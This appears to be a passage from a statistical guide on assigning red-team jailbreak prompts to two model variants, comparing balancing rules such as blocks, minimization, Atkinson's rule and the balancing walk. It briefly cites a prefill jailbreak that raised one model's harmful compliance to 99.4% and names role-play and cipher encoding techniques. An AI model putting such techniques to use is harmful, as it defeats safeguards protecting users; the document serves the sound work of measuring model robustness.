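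Balanced assignment can remove much of the variance even when the overall compliance rate is low. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from Moonshot AI, complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they supplied the first words of its reply, using the same short snippet for every request, it gave harmful help up to 99.4% of the time. Whether a prompt uses this technique therefore almost entirely determines whether the model complies.

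Suppose 5% of arriving prompts used the technique at its highest success rate, the rest were direct requests, and both variants responded as Kimi did. The overall jailbreak rate would be 5.3%, about the same as in the faithfulness experiment, but balancing on the technique would remove 94% of the variance.

| Case | Overall rates on A and B | Highest rate in any group | Variance removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
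| Attacker model, faithfulness experiment | 5.5%, 5.4% | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| Running example | 4.8%, 3.4% | 20% | 11% |
| Two equally common groups | 50%, 42.5% | 90% | 61% |
| Kimi technique in 5% of prompts | 5.3%, 5.3% | 99.4% | 94% |

The gain in the last row is larger than a team would get in practice. A team can't balance on such a technique until someone has discovered it, and a fixed piece of text is a static attack, which the team could replay on both variants instead of assigning it to one.

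The gain also shrinks if only one variant is vulnerable. If B had a fix that reduced the technique's success rate to 0.3%, balancing would remove 44% of the variance instead of 94%. Most of the remaining variance would come from how many prompts using the technique arrived, which no assignment rule controls. The team would hardly need balancing, since it could detect the difference with about 340 prompts even if it assigned them by coin flip.

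### Choosing covariates from past logs

A team that knows a dozen things about each prompt cannot balance all of them equally well, and it doesn't need to. Bai proved that, among all designs that divide units into groups and treat half of each group, the most precise orders the units by *g* and pairs neighbours. Two prompts with different topics, techniques and authors are therefore a good match if they are equally likely to succeed.

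Balancing covariates without considering how well they predict the outcome can produce poor matches. *Bridging Stratification and Regression Adjustment* (Li, 2025) gives the example of a survey in which living in a city predicts the outcome but having a college degree does not. A standard distance measure weights both equally, so it may match a city resident with someone from the countryside because they have the same education. Similarly, if red-teaming success depends mainly on technique, the measure could match prompts that share a harm category but use different techniques.

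The true *g* is unknown, but a team can estimate it from logs of past attacks by fitting a model that predicts success from the covariates. Ideally the logs would cover both variants, but logs from one variant or an earlier version of the model are enough if they give the same ranking of prompts by risk. Bai shows that if the estimate converges to the true *g* as the logs grow, pairing on it is as precise in large samples as pairing on *g* itself. Logs from a somewhat different population of attackers may yield the wrong function, but pairing on that function still does no worse in large samples than not pairing.

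The team can also use the logs to judge whether balancing is worthwhile. If a group of prompts is about equally risky for both variants, the share of variance that balancing removes equals the prediction model's *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. *Nearly Random Designs with Greatly Improved Balance* (Krieger, Azriel and Kapelner, 2016) cites the same rule for normally distributed covariates, where perfect balance leaves 1 − *R*² of the variance. The team should calculate *R*² on attacks that it did not use to fit the model, because a flexible model can fit noise in its own data. Even the twentyfold difference in risk in the running example produces an *R*² of only 0.11, which would look poor in most prediction problems.

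In many experiments, the best single covariate is the outcome measured before treatment. Using data from ten economics experiments, Bai simulated pairing participants on that measurement alone. The standard error was 10% lower on average than under the original designs, and 34% lower in the best case. A new prompt has no earlier outcome to pair on, but results from its author's earlier prompts are often available.

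A team could also try each arriving prompt on an older model before assigning it, but when success is rare, one attempt is a weak guide to a prompt's strength. Suppose the team in the running example could not recognise strong prompts and instead tried every prompt once on a model with A's jailbreak rates. Balancing on the result would remove only about 1.4% of the variance and would require an extra model call for each prompt.

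Errors in recognising strong prompts also reduce the gain. If a classifier flags 70% of strong prompts and 10% of the others, the gain in the running example falls from 11% to just under 4%. Automated classifiers will make such errors when they assign harm categories and technique labels, so the team should estimate the gain using the labels it will have when prompts arrive, even if its logs also contain labels that human reviewers corrected later.

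When the log is small, Bai suggests matching on both the predicted outcome and the covariates, with more weight on the covariates the less certain the fitted model is. A short list of covariates is also sensible. Adding a useless covariate does no harm in the large-sample formula, but in a finite experiment it makes close matches on the useful ones harder to find. Harshaw and colleagues add that the more strictly a design balances particular covariates, the larger its worst-case error becomes, because the dependence it creates between assignments can happen to line up with something nobody measured.

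The team should fix all these choices before the first response arrives. In Morrison's design, the decision to pair a unit may depend on the covariates seen so far but never on the responses. So once the covariates are known, the pairs are fixed and only the coin flips are random. Proposition 1 holds under this condition.

An author's running success rate violates this condition. If A is easier to break, authors whose early prompts happened to go to A will have higher success rates, so the covariate partly reflects earlier assignments. Freezing each author's success rate when the campaign starts avoids the problem.

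Li's method uses outcomes from early in an experiment to guide later pairing. It pairs the first batch of units on covariates alone, then fits a model to that batch's outcomes and uses it to pair the second. It may match a new unit with an old one and give the new unit the opposite treatment. The model never uses a unit's own outcome to predict that outcome, and the experimenter commits to the training procedure in advance. The method assumes that outcomes depend on the covariates in the same way in both batches, which may not hold in red teaming if a new technique spreads between batches.

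### Balancing beforehand or adjusting afterwards

A team can also assign prompts by coin flip and correct for the covariates afterward. The simplest method is post-stratification, which estimates the difference between A and B within each category, then averages these differences, weighted by each category's share of all prompts. In the running example, the true differences are 5 percentage points for strong prompts and 0.5 for the others, so the overall difference is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 points. Sending too many strong prompts to A no longer biases the comparison, because post-stratification compares strong prompts only with strong prompts. Regression adjustment corrects for the covariates with a fitted model and can handle many covariates or continuous ones.

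In large samples, balancing covariates during assignment and adjusting for them afterwards are equally precise. Bai and colleagues show that a simple comparison after fine balancing has the same variance as the best adjusted estimate after coin flips. The running example is large enough for this to hold, since after post-stratification the uneven split that coin flips typically produce raises the variance of the comparison among strong prompts by less than 0.1%. A team with thousands of prompts and only one or two coarse covariates can therefore get nearly all the gain from post-stratification, without a balancing rule.

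The equivalence does not hold when categories are small. *Stratified Permutational Berry–Esseen Bounds and Their Applications to Statistics* (2025) notes that post-stratification needs at least one unit from each arm in every category. Suppose a team classifies 1,000 prompts by 20 techniques and 10 harm categories, which makes 200 cells with an average of five prompts each. If every cell held exactly five prompts and coin flips assigned them, all five would go to the same variant one time in 16, so about 12 of the 200 cells would give no comparison.

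Even the usable cells would be inefficient, because a third of them would split four to one. On average, the variance within a usable cell would be about 17% higher than if every cell split three to two. If the cells explained 11% of the variation in outcomes, post-stratifying on them would leave the estimate about 8% more variable than not adjusting. A rule that evens out the assignments within each cell avoids most of this loss. Merging cells also helps, but loses some of the information in the covariates.

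Regression handles sparse cells better but depends on the fitted model. Suppose the groups differ by *D* on a covariate whose true effect on the outcome is *b*, and the regression estimates that effect as *b̂*. Adjustment then leaves an error of (*b* − *b̂*)*D*. A regression that captured only half the effect of strong prompts would leave half the error from an uneven split. Balancing makes *D* small, so a poor estimate of *b* adds little error. This is why Li argues that balancing complements adjustment and protects against a badly fitted model.

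Balancing is more useful when jailbreaks are rare. The running example has 6,280 prompts but only about 258 expected jailbreaks, so a regression with dozens of covariates would have few jailbreaks from which to estimate each effect. Harshaw and colleagues call balancing "regression adjustment by design" because the estimate behaves as if someone had run a regression with full knowledge of the potential outcomes, although nobody fits one.

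A design must also reduce imbalance quickly enough as the sample grows. Krieger and colleagues note that with coin flips, the difference between the groups' average covariates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Ordinary sampling error shrinks at the same rate, so imbalance accounts for the same share of the variance however many prompts arrive. To remove that share, a design must reduce imbalance faster, which Bai and colleagues call fast balancing. Pairing on one covariate does this because it shrinks the imbalance in proportion to one over the sample size.

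Balancing also leaves less room for selective analysis. A team that finds a difference just short of significance can try other covariates or models until the result improves. Bai and colleagues point out that preregistering the analysis does not fully prevent this, because researchers often leave details such as tuning parameters unspecified. A fixed balancing rule and a simple difference in rates leave the team far fewer choices. The standard error must still account for the balancing, because the usual two-sample formula does not and would give an interval too wide to show the gain in precision.

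A team can combine the two approaches by balancing on a few strong predictors as prompts arrive and adjusting for the rest later. *Covariate Adjustment in Experiments with Matched Pairs* (2023) shows that, with a suitable adjustment, this gives the same large-sample variance as pairing on all the covariates. For red-team prompts, the team might balance on a risk score learned from its logs and adjust for harm category afterwards. This assumes the attackers are oblivious, because adaptive attackers can make later covariates depend on earlier assignments.

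## Assignment rules for prompts sorted into categories

Several assignment rules from clinical trials balance categorical covariates, such as harm category and attack technique. For example, two harm categories and two techniques form four combinations, or cells. Some rules balance every cell, some balance each harm category and each technique, and the simplest balances only the overall total. With categorical covariates, the imbalance is the number of prompts sent to A minus the number sent to B.

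### Three rules and eight prompts

The oldest approach uses shuffled blocks. For each cell, the team prepares a list of short blocks, each with equal numbers of As and Bs in random order. The team then assigns each arriving prompt to the next variant on its cell's list. In a block of two, the first prompt goes to either variant with probability one half, and the second goes to the other variant.

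Bradley Efron proposed the biased coin in 1971. If the variants have received equal numbers of prompts, a fair coin flip decides the next assignment. Otherwise, the variant with fewer prompts gets the next one with probability 2/3. The original rule ignores covariates.

Minimization balances several sets of categories at once without tracking cells. Pocock and Simon introduced its randomized form in *Sequential treatment assignment with balancing for prognostic factors* (1975). A common version favours the variant that would give the smaller sum of squared category imbalances. Since (*x* + 1)² − (*x* − 1)² = 4*x* for a category with imbalance *x*, this reduces to adding the current imbalances of the new prompt's categories. If the total is positive, A is ahead and the rule favours B. *Handling Covariates in the Design of Clinical Trials* (Rosenberger and Sverdlov, 2008) reports that Pocock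 and Simon examined a probability of 3/4 for the favoured variant.

The table shows how all three rules assign eight prompts. The prompts ask for help with weapons or fraud, using either role-play or encoding, which disguises the request in a cipher. Each entry gives the imbalance that the rule uses, the probability of assignment to A, and the variant chosen. Blocks use the imbalance in the prompt's cell, the biased coin uses the overall imbalance, and minimization uses the sum of the harm and technique imbalances. All three rules use the same random draw, and a prompt goes to A if the draw is below the assignment probability.

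| Prompt | Draw | Blocks of two | Biased coin | Minimization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Weapons, role-play | 0.42 | 0; 1/2; A | 0; 1/2; A | 0 + 0; 1/2; A |
| 2. Fraud, encoding | 0.37 | 0; 1/2; A | 1; 1/3; B | 0 + 0; 1/2; A |
| 3. Weapons, encoding | 0.46 | 0; 1/2; A | 0; 1/2; A | 1 + 1; 1/4; B |
| 4. Fraud, role-play | 0.81 | 0; 1/2; B | 1; 1/3; B | 1 + 1; 1/4; B |
| 5. Weapons, role-play | 0.28 | 1; 0; B | 0; 1/2; A | 0 + 0; 1/2; A |
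| 6. Fraud, encoding | 0.45 | 1; 0; B | 1; 1/3; B | 0 + 0; 1/2; A |
| 7. Weapons, encoding | 0.64 | 1; 0; B | 0; 1/2; B | 1 + 1; 1/4; B |
| 8. Fraud, role-play | 0.57 | −1; 1; A | −1; 2/3; A | 1 + 1; 1/4; B |

Every rule assigned four prompts to each variant. Blocks also split every cell evenly, but the last four assignments were fully determined by the earlier ones. The biased coin sent three of the four weapons prompts to A and three of the four fraud prompts to B, because it does not take categories into account.

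In this run, minimization split each harm category and each technique evenly between the variants, but each combination of category and technique went entirely to one variant. A received all the prompts that combined weapons with role-play or fraud with encoding, and B received the rest. With this stream of prompts, minimization produces that split or its mirror image about one time in 25, compared with one time in 128 for coin flips.

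### How large the imbalance can grow

With blocks of two, the imbalance in a cell never exceeds one, and with blocks of four it never exceeds two. The overall imbalance has no such fixed limit, because every cell with an unfinished block can add to it.

Efron's coin sets no absolute limit on the imbalance either, but large imbalances are rare. The formulas in *Exact properties of Efron's biased coin randomization procedure* (Markaryan and Rosenberger, 2010) imply that the variance of the overall imbalance settles at about 4.5 as the number of prompts grows. After an even number of prompts, the groups are equal half the time and differ by ten or more about one time in 500. Under fair coin flips, the variance equals the number of prompts, so a typical imbalance after 6,280 prompts is about 79.

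For decades, statisticians knew minimization's behaviour only from simulations. *On the Theory of Covariate-Adaptive Designs* (Hu and Zhang, 2020) proved that the overall and category imbalances stay bounded in probability as the sample grows, while the imbalance in each cell grows with the square root of the sample size. Simulations with two two-level covariates in *Asymptotic properties of covariate-adaptive randomization* (Hu and Hu, 2012) show the same pattern. As the sample grew from 200 to 1,000 patients, the standard deviation of a category imbalance stayed near 1.15, while that of a cell imbalance rose from about 3.2 to 7.3.

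Cell imbalance matters when the covariates interact. If a prompt's danger is the sum of a harm effect and a technique effect, balancing the categories removes all the error the covariates can predict. Error from any interaction, meaning danger specific to a combination of harm and technique, remains. In simulations of a four-arm trial, *Strong Simultaneous Inference for Restricted Mean Survival Time Processes in Multi-Arm Trials* (2026) found that minimization left the interaction part of the imbalance about as variable as simple randomization would.

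For jailbreaks, the loss is probably modest. Suppose the four cells are equally common, one technique is ten times as dangerous as the other, and one harm category is twice as dangerous as the other. The interaction then accounts for only 9% of the variance in danger between cells, so minimization achieves 91% of the possible gain from balancing. If only one of the four cells is dangerous, minimization achieves two-thirds of the possible gain.

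To fix this problem, Hu and Hu proposed adding the overall and cell imbalances to the sum, each with its own weight. Hu and Zhang proved that any positive weight on the cells keeps every imbalance bounded. At prompt 5 in the table, the category imbalances were zero, but A had already received the only earlier prompt combining weapons with role-play, so the extended rule would have favoured B.

### When cells are nearly empty

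Adding five languages to the earlier example of 20 techniques and ten harm categories would make 1,000 cells. If 1,000 prompts fell evenly at random across them, about 37% of the cells would be empty and another 37% would hold a single prompt. No assignment rule can balance the two variants within a cell that holds only one prompt.

Hu and Hu simulated a similar case with 500 patients and ten two-level covariates, which make 1,024 cells. On average, 61% of the cells were empty. Blocks of four within cells left a mean overall imbalance of 17.1 patients, hardly better than the 17.8 expected from coin flips. Minimization left a mean imbalance of 0.8 patients, and the version that also weighs imbalance within cells left 1.0.

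Therneau (1993), in *How many Stratification Factors is "Too Many" to Use*, measured how balance on one covariate worsens as a trial adds others. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) imbalance in a category containing 50 of 100 patients. Coin flips would give 7.1, and a design that made the two groups equal in size but ignored the category would give 5.

| Two-level covariates | Cells | Blocks of two | Minimization without a coin | Minimization with a 2/3 coin |
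| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 3.9 |

Blocks fail because each cell with an odd number of patients leaves one unpaired, and the resulting imbalances add up at random. Therneau's rule of thumb is that blocks lose about half their benefit once cells average two patients each. By the same calculation, when cells average ten patients, blocks leave about a tenth of the imbalance variance that would remain if only the group sizes were equalized.

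Therneau concluded that a 2/3 coin badly compromises minimization's balance. That conclusion is reasonable for 100 patients, but the lost balance matters less in a red-teaming campaign because the imbalance under the 2/3 coin does not keep growing with the sample. With 1,000 prompts, fair coin flips would typically leave an imbalance of 22 in a category of 500. Therneau found an imbalance of 3.7 with the 2/3 coin and ten covariates. Even if the imbalance were twice that here, its variance would be only about a tenth of the variance under fair coin flips.

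### Atkinson's rule

Minimization treats an imbalance of five the same way in a category of ten prompts as in one of a thousand. Atkinson (1982), in *Optimum Biased Coin Designs for Sequential Clinical-Trials with Prognostic Factors*, started instead from the precision of the final estimate. Suppose the team will estimate the difference between A and B with a regression that includes the covariates. After *n* prompts, the variance of that estimate is proportional to

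$$\frac{1}{n-L}, \qquad L = b^{\mathsf T}(F^{\mathsf T}F)^{-1}b$$

where *F* has one row for each prompt, containing a 1 and the prompt's covariates, and *b* is the sum of the rows sent to A minus the sum of the rows sent to B. *L* is the loss, the number of prompts' worth of information that imbalance costs. The D<sub>A</sub>-optimal choice, named after a criterion from the theory of experimental design, is the assignment that reduces the variance most.

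Atkinson's rule makes that choice more likely without always forcing it. Code earlier assignments as +1 for A and −1 for B, and fit a regression that predicts them from the covariates. Let *u* be its prediction for the new prompt, so a positive *u* means that similar prompts have mostly gone to A. The new prompt goes to A with probability

$$\frac{(1-u)^2}{(1-u)^2+(1+u)^2}$$

Suppose that after the biased coin's eight assignments, a ninth prompt arrives that again combines weapons with role-play. Weapons prompts have an average assignment of +0.5, and so do role-play prompts. The regression adds the two effects and predicts *u* = 1, so the prompt is certain to go to B. For a prompt combining weapons with encoding, *u* would be 0, and a fair coin flip would decide the assignment.

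The correction weakens as prompts accumulate. With one covariate, if A is ahead by 10 in a category of 500 prompts, *u* is 0.02 and the probability of assigning the next prompt to A is 0.48. Efron's coin, applied within the category, would still assign it to A with probability 1/3.

*Selecting a Biased-Coin Design* (Atkinson, 2014) gives the expected loss in large samples as *q* under coin flips and *q*/5 under Atkinson's rule, where *q* is the number of regression coefficients other than the difference between variants. Twenty techniques and ten harm categories, without interactions, give *q* = 29. With 1,000 prompts, coin flips followed by regression would waste about 29 of them, and Atkinson's rule about 6. With one two-level covariate, *q* is 2, so Atkinson's rule would save only about 1.6 prompts.

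These formulas assume that outcomes vary equally on both variants, which is not quite true of jailbreaks. Rosenberger and Sverdlov stress that for yes-or-no outcomes an even split is not always the most precise. In the running example, however, the most precise split would send 53% of strong prompts to A and reduce the variance of the comparison among them by only 0.3%. Uneven targets can also cause drift within cells. *A General (Non-Markovian) Framework for Covariate Adaptive Randomization* (2026) found that minimization with unequal target shares makes this drift grow in proportion to the sample size.

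Atkinson's rule takes more work to run and went unused for a long time. In *The Pursuit of Balance in Sequential Randomized Trials*, Guiteras, Levine and Polley (2015) believed their trial of clean water and handwashing in Dhaka was the first to use D<sub>A</sub>-optimal assignment in the field. They point out that the regression cannot be fitted to the first few units, so those need random assignment or a small numerical adjustment.

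### Predictable assignments

An attacker who can guess which variant comes next can tailor the prompt to it, so a team also has to consider how predictable a rule is. The last assignment in a block is always certain. In blocks of four, the third is also certain when the first two match, so a third of all assignments are certain on average. Minimization without a coin makes every assignment certain except when there is a tie, and Therneau notes that nearly every patient's assignment is certain. Atkinson's rule can make an early assignment certain, as the ninth prompt shows, but Efron's coin and minimization with a coin never do.

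Atkinson simulated trials with four covariates and measured how often someone who knew the running totals would guess the 200th assignment correctly. The loss is the amount of information lost to imbalance after regression adjustment, expressed as a number of patients out of 200. The figure for coin flips comes from the large-sample formula.

| Rule | Loss | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flips | 5.0 | 50% |
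| Blocks of two within cells | 1.6 | 75% |
| Efron's coin within cells | 2.5 | 62% |
| Minimization without a coin | 1.5 | 93% |
| Minimization with a 2/3 coin | 2.0 | 64% |
| Atkinson's rule | 1.0 | 56% |

The comparison favours Atkinson's rule somewhat, because the covariates were continuous and the other rules had to split each into two categories. Even so, adding a coin to minimization loses only half a patient's worth of information and makes the assignments far harder to guess. A team that plans to adjust for the covariates has little reason to use minimization without the coin.

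### Choosing a rule

The choice of rule depends mainly on how many prompts the team expects per cell. Blocks of two work well with as few as ten. Efron's coin, applied separately in each cell, leaves about nine times as much imbalance variance as blocks of two, so it needs roughly 100 prompts per cell.

| Expected prompts per cell | Cells in a campaign of 2,000 prompts | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
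| 100 or more | Up to 20 | Efron's coin within each cell, or coin flips with post-stratification |
| 10 to 100 | 20 to 200 | Blocks within each cell if attackers cannot exploit certain assignments; otherwise minimization with a 3/4 coin and half the weight on cells |
| Fewer than 10 | More than 200 | Minimization with a 3/4 coin and equal weights on each covariate and on cells |

The weights follow Hu and Zhang's suggestions. Cells are rarely equal in size, so the team should check the expected number of prompts in the most dangerous cells, where imbalance matters most. If one combination of harm and technique is especially important, Therneau suggests entering the pair as a single covariate.

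Atkinson's rule can replace minimization in the last row if the team will analyse the results by regression and has enough prompts to fit the regression. If a covariate is slow or expensive to determine when a prompt arrives, the team can leave it out of the assignment and adjust for it in the analysis. *A Connection Between Covariate Adjustment and Stratified Randomization in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024) describes including every important covariate in the assignment as "desirable but not essential".

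## Assignment rules for prompts with many features

Sorting prompts into cells works poorly when their features are numeric. A classifier may give each prompt a risk score, and a language model can convert its text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. Recording each number only as high or low discards information, and doing this for just 20 numbers creates about a million cells.

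Other assignment rules use the numbers directly. On-arrival matching pairs a new prompt with a similar earlier one, if there is one, and assigns the two to opposite variants. The pigeonhole design groups similar prompts into boxes that the team fixes in advance and balances the variants within each box. The balancing walk keeps the feature totals of the two groups close without matching similar prompts.

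### Matching prompts as they arrive

Kapelner and Krieger proposed in 2014 to build matched pairs while units are still arriving. Their design keeps a reservoir of prompts that have no partner yet. When a new prompt arrives, the design finds the closest one in the reservoir. If the two are close enough, the new prompt goes to the opposite variant from its match, and the match leaves the reservoir. Otherwise, a coin flip assigns the new prompt to a variant, and the prompt joins the reservoir. Every prompt still has an even chance of going to either variant, because it is assigned either by a coin flip or opposite to a prompt that was.

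They measure closeness by the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the features by their spread and accounts for correlations between them. With their usual setting, two prompts match if they are closer than 90% of randomly chosen pairs. For a single, normally distributed risk score, matched prompts differ by at most about 0.18 standard deviations.

This cutoff barely changes as prompts accumulate, so the pairs do not keep getting closer. Morrison points out that the design therefore never quite achieves all the variance reduction that matching allows. With one score the loss is tiny. If a prompt's danger rises linearly with the score, partners 0.18 standard deviations apart leave less than 2% of the variance that perfect matching would remove.

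Morrison's own reservoir design shrinks the cutoff. It standardises the features and measures ordinary straight-line distance. Prompt number *t* can match only within the radius

$$\lambda_t = t^{-1/((2+\delta)d)}$$

where *d* is the number of features and δ is a small positive number. The formula follows from a limit on the size of the reservoir. No two prompts left in it at the end can lie within the final radius of each other, because the later one would have found a match on arrival. Only so many points fit into a space at that spacing, and their number grows like (1/λ)<sup>d</sup>, which is slightly slower than the square root of the number of prompts. The unmatched share therefore falls towards zero while the pairs become ever closer. The team does not need to know in advance how many prompts will arrive.

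The exponent contains *d*, so the radius shrinks more slowly with each added feature. The table gives the radius at the thousandth prompt and the typical distance between two random prompts with independent features, both in standard deviations. The radius is for δ set to zero, as in Morrison's simulations.

| Features | Matching radius | Typical distance between two prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
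| 1 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 14.1 |

With ten independent, normally distributed features, only about one in seven campaigns of 1,000 prompts would produce any matches. All the other prompts would join the reservoir, and the design would amount to assigning prompts by coin flip.

Kapelner and Krieger's rule has a different problem. Its cutoff depends on how pairs rank by distance, so it keeps making matches when prompts have many features, but the matches are poor. With 100 normally distributed features, a pair can pass the 10% cutoff and still be 91% as far apart as two random prompts typically are.

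Morrison advises matching only on the features likely to predict the outcome best, or on the first few principal components, the combinations of features that capture most of the variation between units. Principal components are risky for prompts because an embedding may vary mostly with topic and language, which may have little to do with whether an attack works. A risk score fitted to past logs is safer. It reduces all the features to one number, and both reservoir designs work well in one dimension.

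### The pigeonhole design

Zhao and Zhou (2022), in *Pigeonhole Design*, divide the range of the features into boxes of equal size before the experiment starts, which avoids the search for neighbours. Within each box, their rule assigns prompts as blocks of two would. Towards the end of the experiment, it ignores the features and only evens out the overall group sizes.

In their example, four users arrive in order with values 0.1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 on a single feature. One box holds values below 0.5 and the other holds the rest. Suppose coin flips send the first user to A and the second to B. The third user then goes to B, because the first user is in the same box and went to A. The fourth arrives in the final phase and goes to A, which has only one user so far.

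Zhao and Zhou score the outcome by pairing each member of one group with a member of the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. Here 0.1 pairs with 0.4 and 0.9 with 0.7, for a total of 0.5. A random split into two equal groups would average 0.7.

Smaller boxes give closer pairs but leave more prompts unpaired. For one feature, Zhao and Zhou's best compromise is *T*<sup>2/3</sup> boxes, so a campaign of 1,000 prompts would have 100 boxes and use the last ten prompts to even out the groups. The total distance then grows roughly with the cube root of the number of prompts, compared with the square root for a random split.

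With two or more features, the recommended number of boxes is close to the number of prompts. If 1,000 prompts fell at random into 1,000 boxes, about 43% of them would have no partner in their box. Zhao and Zhou prove that with three or more features, the total distance still grows no faster than under the best pairing possible if all arrivals were known in advance. This guarantee is limited because the best pairing is also poor. With 20 features that each run from 0 to 1, 1,000 prompts can all lie at least 0.7 from one another.

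Their simulations show the same decline. With one uniformly distributed feature, the pigeonhole design produced much smaller distances than a random split, but the advantage shrank with two and five features and was negligible with 20.

Features with only two values cause less trouble than continuous ones, because prompts that share a value match on it exactly. Zhao and Zhou recommend giving each two-valued feature two boxes and dividing only the continuous features finely. But their advice is meant for online platforms, where experiments typically include 100,000 to a million users. In most red-teaming campaigns, ten yes-or-no features would leave too few prompts in each box, just as they would in each block.

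### The balancing walk

The balancing walk of Arbour and colleagues describes each prompt by a list of features *x*, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to at most 1. It also keeps a running imbalance *w*, the sum of the lists sent to A minus the sum of those sent to B. To compare the two, it multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, which gives *w*·*x*. A positive value means that A already has a surplus of prompts like the new one. When the two groups are meant to be equal, the new prompt goes to A with probability

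$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{w\cdot x}{c}\right), \qquad c = 2\ln\frac{2T}{\varepsilon}$$

The formula fails if the absolute value of *w*·*x* ever exceeds *c*, and ε is the chance of failure the team accepts. For 1,000 prompts and ε = 0.05, *c* is 2 ln 40,000, or about 21.

Suppose there are two features, the imbalance is (6, −3) and the new prompt is (0.8, 0.6). Then *w*·*x* is 4.8 − 1.8 = 3, and the prompt goes to A with probability ½(1 − 3/21), or 0.43. If it goes to A, the imbalance becomes (6.8, −2.4). Each assignment takes only this product and one addition, so the last takes no longer than the first. If *w*·*x* exceeds *c*, Arbour and colleagues recommend resetting the imbalance to zero and continuing, which at most doubles their bound on the error.

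How much balance does this produce? Take the simplest case, in which every prompt has the same single feature, equal to 1. The imbalance *w* is then the number of prompts sent to A minus the number sent to B. The next assignment adds +1 or −1, with an average of −*w*/*c*. Squaring the new imbalance and averaging gives a rule for its variance *V*:

$$V_t = \left(1-\frac{2}{c}\right)V_{t-1} + 1$$

The variance stops growing at *c*/2, or about 11, where the two terms on the right add up to the old value. It reaches this level within about 50 prompts. If coin flips assigned the prompts, the variance after 1,000 prompts would be 1,000.

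Now suppose that the prompts divide evenly among several unrelated directions, so that a prompt in one direction carries no information about the others. Each direction then has its own imbalance and contains only its share of the 1,000 prompts.

| Directions | Prompts in each | Imbalance variance, coin flips | Imbalance variance, balancing walk | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.6 | 99% |
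| 10 | 100 | 100 | 10.6 | 89% |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 9.1 | 54% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 33% |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 17% |

With 100 directions, the walk corrects little of the imbalance before the prompts run out. If danger depended equally on all 100, the walk would achieve only a third of the gain that perfect balance allows. In the running example, that gain would be just under 4% of the variance, compared with 11% for perfect balance.

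Arbour and colleagues' theory guarantees even less. It bounds the variance in any direction by *c*, which is 21 here, but coin flips give a variance of only 10 in a direction with ten prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is lower than the variance from coin flips only if there are fewer than about 47 equally common directions.

Embeddings vary far more along some directions than others. A direction that accounts for a tenth of the total squared length behaves roughly like a feature present in only 100 of the 1,000 prompts. The walk therefore balances the main directions of an embedding well and barely balances the minor ones, which helps only if a prompt's danger depends on the main directions. The length limit applies to the whole list of features, so each added feature leaves less room for the others.

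A short list of good features avoids the problem. In the running example, the team could use just a constant and a flag for strong prompts, each scaled to fit the length limit. The constant keeps the group sizes close. With 6,280 prompts, *c* is about 25, and the variance of the imbalance in strong prompts settles near 25, compared with 1,256 under coin flips. One variant would typically receive about five more strong prompts than the other, instead of 35. Blocks or Efron's coin could do the same for a yes-or-no flag, but the walk works equally well with a continuous risk score.

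The corrections are small. In the single-feature case, a typical imbalance of about 3 moves the assignment probability only 0.08 from one half. Someone who knew the running imbalance would guess about 56% of assignments correctly, the same as under Atkinson's rule in the comparison above.

They are gentle because *c* has to be large enough to cover unlucky sequences. A team could choose a smaller value. With *c* = 10, the reduction for 100 directions rises from 33% to 55%, but the formal guarantee no longer applies, so the team should first run the walk on old logs to see how often it would have to restart.

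The walk also balances only totals. Zhao and Zhou illustrate this weakness with eight users who form four close pairs. If two whole pairs go to one group and two to the other, the group averages can be equal even though no user has a close counterpart in the opposite group. Minimization had the same fault when it sent whole combinations of harm and technique to one variant. If a team suspects that two features are dangerous only together, it can add their product to the list of features.

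### The robustness parameter

Harshaw and colleagues show that if every prompt has an even chance of going to either variant, all designs have the same average error variance across all possible patterns of danger. Balancing some features can therefore reduce the error for some patterns only by increasing it for others. Matched pairs, for example, eliminate the error if the average of the two potential outcomes is the same for both partners, but double the variance if the partners' averages are equal in size and opposite in sign. Jailbreak outcomes are never negative, so the variance cannot double in this way.

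Harshaw et al. and Arbour et al. both control this trade-off with a robustness parameter φ between 0 and 1. They give every prompt an extra feature that no other prompt has. No assignment can balance a feature that occurs only once, so the extra features only reduce the weight on the real ones. In the balancing walk, this multiplies *w*·*x* by 1 − φ. At φ = 1, the walk assigns each prompt by a coin flip. At φ = 0.5, the imbalance variance in the single-feature case settles at 21 instead of 11, and with 100 directions the reduction falls from 33% to 19%.

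Arbour and colleagues use φ to bound the error. Let μ<sub>t</sub> be the average of prompt *t*'s two potential outcomes. With probability at least 1 − ε, the mean squared error of the inverse-probability estimate is at most

$$\frac{4c}{T^2}\,\min_{\beta}\left[\frac{1}{\varphi}\sum_t(\mu_t-\beta\cdot x_t)^2+\frac{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}{1-\varphi}\right]$$

Ridge regression, which predicts outcomes from features while penalising large coefficients β, minimises the expression in brackets. The first term measures the part of the danger that the features fail to predict, and the second is the penalty. The bound means that the walk performs well whenever a linear formula with modest coefficients *could* have predicted the outcomes.

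For rare jailbreaks, the bound is too loose to be useful. Assigning prompts by coin flip gives an error variance of 4/*T*² times the sum of the μ<sub>t</sub>². In the running example, even each prompt's true risk explains only about a quarter of that sum, since most of the variation is chance. With φ = 0.5, the bound allows an error variance about 37 times that of coin flips.

The walk would do better than this bound. If prompts come independently from a stable population, the part of the outcome that the features cannot predict adds exactly as much error as it would under coin flips. The bound is high because it also covers the worst order of arrival that an oblivious attacker could choose.

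A team with one or two strong predictors therefore has little reason to choose a large φ. A larger φ makes more sense if the team has many features that may not be predictive, or if it expects the mix of prompts to change unpredictably.

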